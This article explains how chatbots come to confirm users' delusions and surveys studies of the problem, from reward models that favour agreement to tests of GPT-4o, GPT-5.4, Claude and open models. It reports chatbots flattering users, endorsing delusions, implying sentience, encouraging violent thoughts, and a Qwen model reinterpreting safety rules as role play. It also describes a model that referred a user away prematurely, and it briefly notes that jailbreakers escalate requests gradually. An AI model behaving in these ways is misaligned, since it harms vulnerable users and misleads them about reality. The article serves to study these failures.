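Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. This model can continue an argument for or against almost anything, so they train it further to give answers that people like. In the usual method, the model writes two answers to the same question and a person picks the better one. The developers use many thousands of these choices to build a second program, the reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher.

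The weak point is that people like agreement. Sharma and colleagues got Claude 1.3 to admit to mistakes it had not made. They also found that people and reward models sometimes rated a well-written answer that matched the user's opinion above a correct one.

Even a slight preference among raters for agreement can make a chatbot agree much more often. Suppose raters choose an agreeing answer over an equally good disagreeing one 60% of the time, or at odds of 1.5 to 1. Under the standard formula, the reward model then scores the agreeing answer higher by ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If training runs its full course, it multiplies the chatbot's odds of agreeing by e^(0.41/β). Developers choose β, and a higher value keeps the chatbot closer to its earlier behavior. A chatbot that used to agree half the time will agree 69% of the time if β is 0.5, and 98% of the time if β is 0.1. Real training also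 rewards accuracy and caution, which reduces this effect.

Chatbots can learn to reinforce delusions without anyone intending it. A rater who compares two replies about a job application may reasonably prefer the warmer one, and a chatbot trained on such ratings then carries that warmth into conversations that no rater saw.

### What does a long conversation change?

When a user sends a message, the software passes the model the conversation so far, including the model's own replies, and the model produces a continuation that fits. The amount of text the model can take in is called the context window. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) explains that the original ChatGPT could take in only about 3,000 words, so it lost the start of a conversation after a few exchanges. Some current models can take in several hundred thousand words.

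If a user's first message is that the neighbours are sending him signals, only the model's training and the developer's instructions guide its reply. After a hundred messages in which both sides have discussed the signals as real, a reply that doubts them fits badly with the conversation so far. People who try to break a chatbot's safety rules exploit this tendency to stay consistent by starting with harmless requests and escalating gradually, and a delusional user may do the same without meaning to.

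In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) call the accumulated agreement "narrative debt". They simulated 4,200 conversations between six chatbots and a language model playing a distressed user, and matched each delusional conversation with one in which the user was just as distressed but not delusional. Long runs of replies that accepted the user's premise were correlated with fewer suggestions to seek help when the user was delusional (−0.44), but with slightly more when the user was only distressed (+0.26). Runs of comforting replies were correlated with fewer suggestions in both cases.

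This suggests that accepting the premise contributes more than a warm tone to the harm specific to delusions, which fits the rule of therapeutic neutrality. But Aquilina and colleagues offer narrative debt only as a hypothesis, since a correlation is not proof that the earlier replies caused the later failures.

Many chatbots also carry information from one conversation to the next. A new chat used to start with no record of earlier ones, but a chatbot with memory may start with a note that the user is investigating his neighbours. Some users carry context over themselves. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes one who had a chatbot write a "ritualistic message" to preserve its personality, then pasted it into conversation after conversation. It is hard to say how much memory adds to the problem, because most tests run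 without it.

### What happened with GPT-4o?

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it had released on 13 May 2024. Users were soon posting examples of ChatGPT lavishing praise on bad and even dangerous ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. It said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. In a fuller account in May, it added that it had begun rewarding the model for users' thumbs-up ratings, which weakened the reward that had limited flattery. It also said that ChatGPT's memory feature had made the flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that this happened generally.

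Withdrawing the update restored the previous version of GPT-4o, which had its own problems. Nicholls and colleagues tested the original May 2024 release, almost a year older than the bad update, and placed it among the high-risk models. The bad update also lasted only a few days, so it cannot explain cases of psychosis spread over two years.

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default. Many users complained that it was cold, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. A developer that makes its chatbot less agreeable may therefore lose customers, some of whom are attached to the trait that harms others.

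### How do chatbots respond when researchers test them?

Researchers at Columbia University tested three versions of ChatGPT in a study that JAMA Network summarised in March 2026. They wrote 79 messages showing signs of psychosis, such as paranoia or grandiosity, and 79 ordinary messages of similar length and style. On 28 and 29 August 2025 they sent each message once to the free ChatGPT, to GPT-4o and to the paid GPT-5. Clinicians rated each reply as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate, without knowing which version had produced it.

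News reports give different figures for ChatGPT's free version. Dolan (2026), in *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*, gives 26, while Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations* (2026) gives 43. Both are correct, because the preprint of *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* reports two analyses. Analysing all three versions together gives an odds ratio of 26 for the free version and 8.5 for GPT-5. Analysing each version separately gives 43 for the free version, 14 for GPT-4o and 9 for GPT-5.

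These figures compare odds, not probabilities, although the headline and the researchers describe them as "times more likely". If, for example, 10% of ordinary messages got a less than fully appropriate reply, odds 26 times as high would mean that 74% of psychotic messages did, which is about seven times the share and still a very poor result.

Amandeep Jutla, one of the researchers, told Dolan they had found no real difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5. But the margins of error were so wide (6 to 37 for GPT-4o and 4 to 21 for GPT-5) that the test could easily have missed a moderate improvement. Jutla also thinks single messages may understate the danger, because many reported cases involved very long conversations.

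Moore, Anthis and colleagues studied such conversations directly, using a language model to label 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. Most of the chats whose model they could identify were with GPT-4o. The chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5% of its messages and implied that it was sentient in 21.2%. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within three messages.

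Some of the paper's other figures conflict. It puts sycophancy at more than 70% of chatbot messages in one place and more than 80% in another. It also reports that the chatbot encouraged users' violent thoughts in a third of cases, then gives 17%. The 17% may be a mix-up with the 16.7% of cases in which the chatbot *discouraged* violence.

All 19 people had come forward because of harm, so we can learn from their logs what a bad case looks like, but not how common bad cases are. Interviewed by Dupré (2026) in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, Moore said only that chatbots appear to feed these spirals or at least contribute to them.

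### Have newer models improved?

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) is the best comparison of old and new models, and it reuses many of the same logs. It used 589 excerpts, most about 20 messages long, from 18 users' conversations. At each user message, a different model wrote the next reply, and another model checked it for harmful behaviour. The "delusional" column below covers endorsing a delusion, claiming sentience, exaggerating the chatbot's abilities and talking of awakening or emergence.

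| Source of the replies | Delusional | Romantic or emotional bond | Helps with harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots in the original chats | 86.2% | 67.0% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 50.3% | 36.0% | 6.7% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% | 53.4% | 11.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 11.1% | under 1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.2% | 7.1% | 0.0% |

When run again, GPT-4o did much better than the chatbots in the original chats, most of which were also GPT-4o. The researchers had picked excerpts in which the original replies were harmful, so a fresh attempt was likely to look better. Missing memory and hidden instructions may also account for some of the gap. It is fairer to compare GPT-4o with GPT-5.4 under the same conditions, where the delusional share was more than two thirds lower for GPT-5.4.

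Progress has been uneven. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.1% on delusional behaviour, worse than the smaller Flash-Lite at 56.0%. The small Chinese model Qwen3.5-9B rarely behaved delusionally but discouraged self-harm or violence in only 5.0% of the relevant replies, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4, so a model can evidently avoid agreeing with delusions and still fail to help. OpenAI and Google partly funded the work and an OpenAI model did the scoring, which is a reason to want a replication, though the results are unfavourable to Google.

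Aquilina and colleagues found a wider gap in their simulations. GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed delusions in fewer than 5% of replies, while four models that anyone can download did so in 41% to 61%. A 16-turn conversation with an invented user is probably an easier test than a conversation with a real user who has a long history, so the first two models may exceed 5% in real use.

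Researchers disagree about how long conversations affect the better models. Moore, Mock and colleagues found that adding 100 messages of earlier conversation raised GPT-5.4's delusional share by about four percentage points. With 350 more messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Nicholls and colleagues found the opposite for two models. They gave five models up to 116 turns of a conversation in which a fictional user, Lee, comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation, and then sent test messages. According to 404 Media, one asked the model to confirm that Lee's reflection was a malevolent entity. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro tended to get worse as the history grew. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 intervened more, sometimes taking responsibility for the earlier replies so that the change of tone would not feel like a betrayal.

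Both results could be right. Lee's story gets steadily more alarming, so a longer history contains more evidence that something is wrong, but the extra messages in a real log may be rambling or affectionate and contain no such evidence. The real logs are closer to the conversations chatbots have with users, so I would not rely on a model's good results with Lee to predict how it would behave three months into a romance with a user.

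In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) tested how soon models recognize signs of psychosis. They sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day of a month, from a user who starts with questions about online tracking and drifts into psychosis. Claude Opus 4.5 began treating the situation as a possible mental health problem on day 5, GPT-4o on day 22 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on day 26. Four models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, never did. The researchers ran each model through the script only once, so small differences in timing mean little.

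Even a sound result can quickly go out of date. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5's behaviour through the same programmers' interface in August and October 2025. In August, harmful behaviour outweighed helpful behaviour about ten to one, and in October the ratio was roughly reversed. Results also differed between the interface and the app that ordinary people use. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the interface as in the app, while GPT-5 did slightly better through the interface.

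None of these studies included Alisa AI or Sber's GigaChat, and Izvestia ran its August trial on ChatGPT and Claude. Moore, Anthis and colleagues excluded non-English logs, so their findings may not apply even to ChatGPT in Russian.

### Which safeguards work?

Developers can train a model on better examples. OpenAI had more than 170 clinicians write ideal replies to messages about mental health and rate the chatbot's own replies, according to its October 2025 post on sensitive conversations. By the clinicians' ratings, the updated GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o in difficult mental health conversations. The drop from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 in the replayed chats also suggests that training can work, though OpenAI changed much else between the two. Aquilina and colleagues suspect that a lack of such examples partly explains why the downloadable models did so badly. The examples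 probably won't cover every case, because clinicians can write replies for a few thousand situations but not for a delusion unique to one user that has developed over hundreds of messages.

Companies can also use written rules, either by training a model to follow a published code of conduct, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, or by placing a short instruction before every conversation. When Aquilina and colleagues gave the four weaker models a standing safety instruction, the odds that a reply would point the user towards help rose by 71%, but the models did not confirm delusions significantly less. A model can also interpret a rule in a way that defeats its purpose. Moore, Mock and colleagues read the reasoning that a large Qwen model wrote out before replying, and found that it often treated a conversation as permitted by classing it as role play or metaphor. In one case it wrote that it should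 not claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense", but that within the story the user's love made it alive.

A classifier, a program that sorts messages into categories, can watch for signs of trouble and change how the chatbot replies. Models already recognise distress, the obvious sign to look for. In the last four turns of the simulated conversations, when users mentioned self-harm or violence, the models rated nearly all the users as distressed, whether or not they were delusional. Yet OLMo-3-7B suggested help in only 8.3% of its replies to delusional users, compared with 37.2% for the others. Making the weaker models assess distress before each reply reduced harmful replies in ordinary conversations, but not when the user was delusional.

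The only approach that significantly reduced the confirming of delusions was to have the model check for them and then draft advice to itself on how to respond. This depends on the check being right, but OLMo missed 80% of delusional messages, and Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62% of messages from users who were only distressed. False flags could lead a chatbot to treat a grieving person as psychotic. Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychosis*, used a running score instead of a yes-or-no check. Users' delusional language increased much more slowly when the chatbot's replies were adjusted to this score, though again in simulated conversations.

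Routing means handing a sensitive conversation to another model. OpenAI's system moves some of these conversations to models that reason at length before replying. Kirgis and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot test this at scale, because it happens only in the app. In the replayed chats, setting GPT-5.4 to reason harder cut delusional behaviour by 2.6 percentage points, which could be chance, while the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 was 35 points. These results hint that routing helps mainly when it replaces a worse model with a better one. It also fails whenever the classifier that triggers it fails.

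ChatGPT also shows reminders to take a break during long sessions. They might help with lost sleep, but users can dismiss them with a click, and I know of no published trial of their effect on psychosis. In *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues have designed a small comparison in which the chatbot, rather than the user, gets the reminder. It is told to stay grounded at intervals, once at the start, or never.

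The chatbot itself can suggest a break, but the models in Sterna and colleagues' test differed sharply in whether and when they did so. GPT-5.1 eventually recognised the crisis but never advised the user to step away from the chatbot, and kept offering to help. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave that advice on day 3, when the user had only slept badly and worried about his devices. The researchers count this as a failure too, because the model sent the user away before giving him much chance to learn about such experiences or check his fears against reality. Even a well-timed referral has limits. In one of Kirgis and colleagues' conversations, the simulated user reported calling a crisis line, riding in an ambulance and arriving at hospital while still typing to ChatGPT, which responded encouragingly throughout.

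### Is it true that a chatbot has "no mechanism"?

Whether Alisa's statement is true depends on whether "mechanism" means a hard rule, a trained tendency to resist delusions, or a guarantee.

Probably no chatbot has a working hard rule that blocks every reply endorsing a delusion, because nobody can write down what the rule should block. In 2018, Yandex could make Alisa dodge two questions about the president because it knew their wording. But "My phone is listening to me" may be a complaint about advertising, a joke or a symptom, and the right reply depends on which. Yandex may well have softer rules, such as an instruction to recommend a doctor, but only the company can say whether it does.

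Outsiders can test the claim about training, and the answer varies from model to model. The claim would be false for GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which resisted delusions in more than 95% of their replies, but much closer to the truth for the downloadable models that confirmed delusions about half the time. Alisa could fall anywhere in that range.

No chatbot is guaranteed never to confirm a delusion, and the remaining failures matter because heavy users receive so many replies. Some people in the chat-log study exchanged tens of thousands of messages with their chatbots. If a chatbot confirmed a delusion in 1% of its replies, someone who received 10,000 replies about that delusion would see it confirmed about 100 times.
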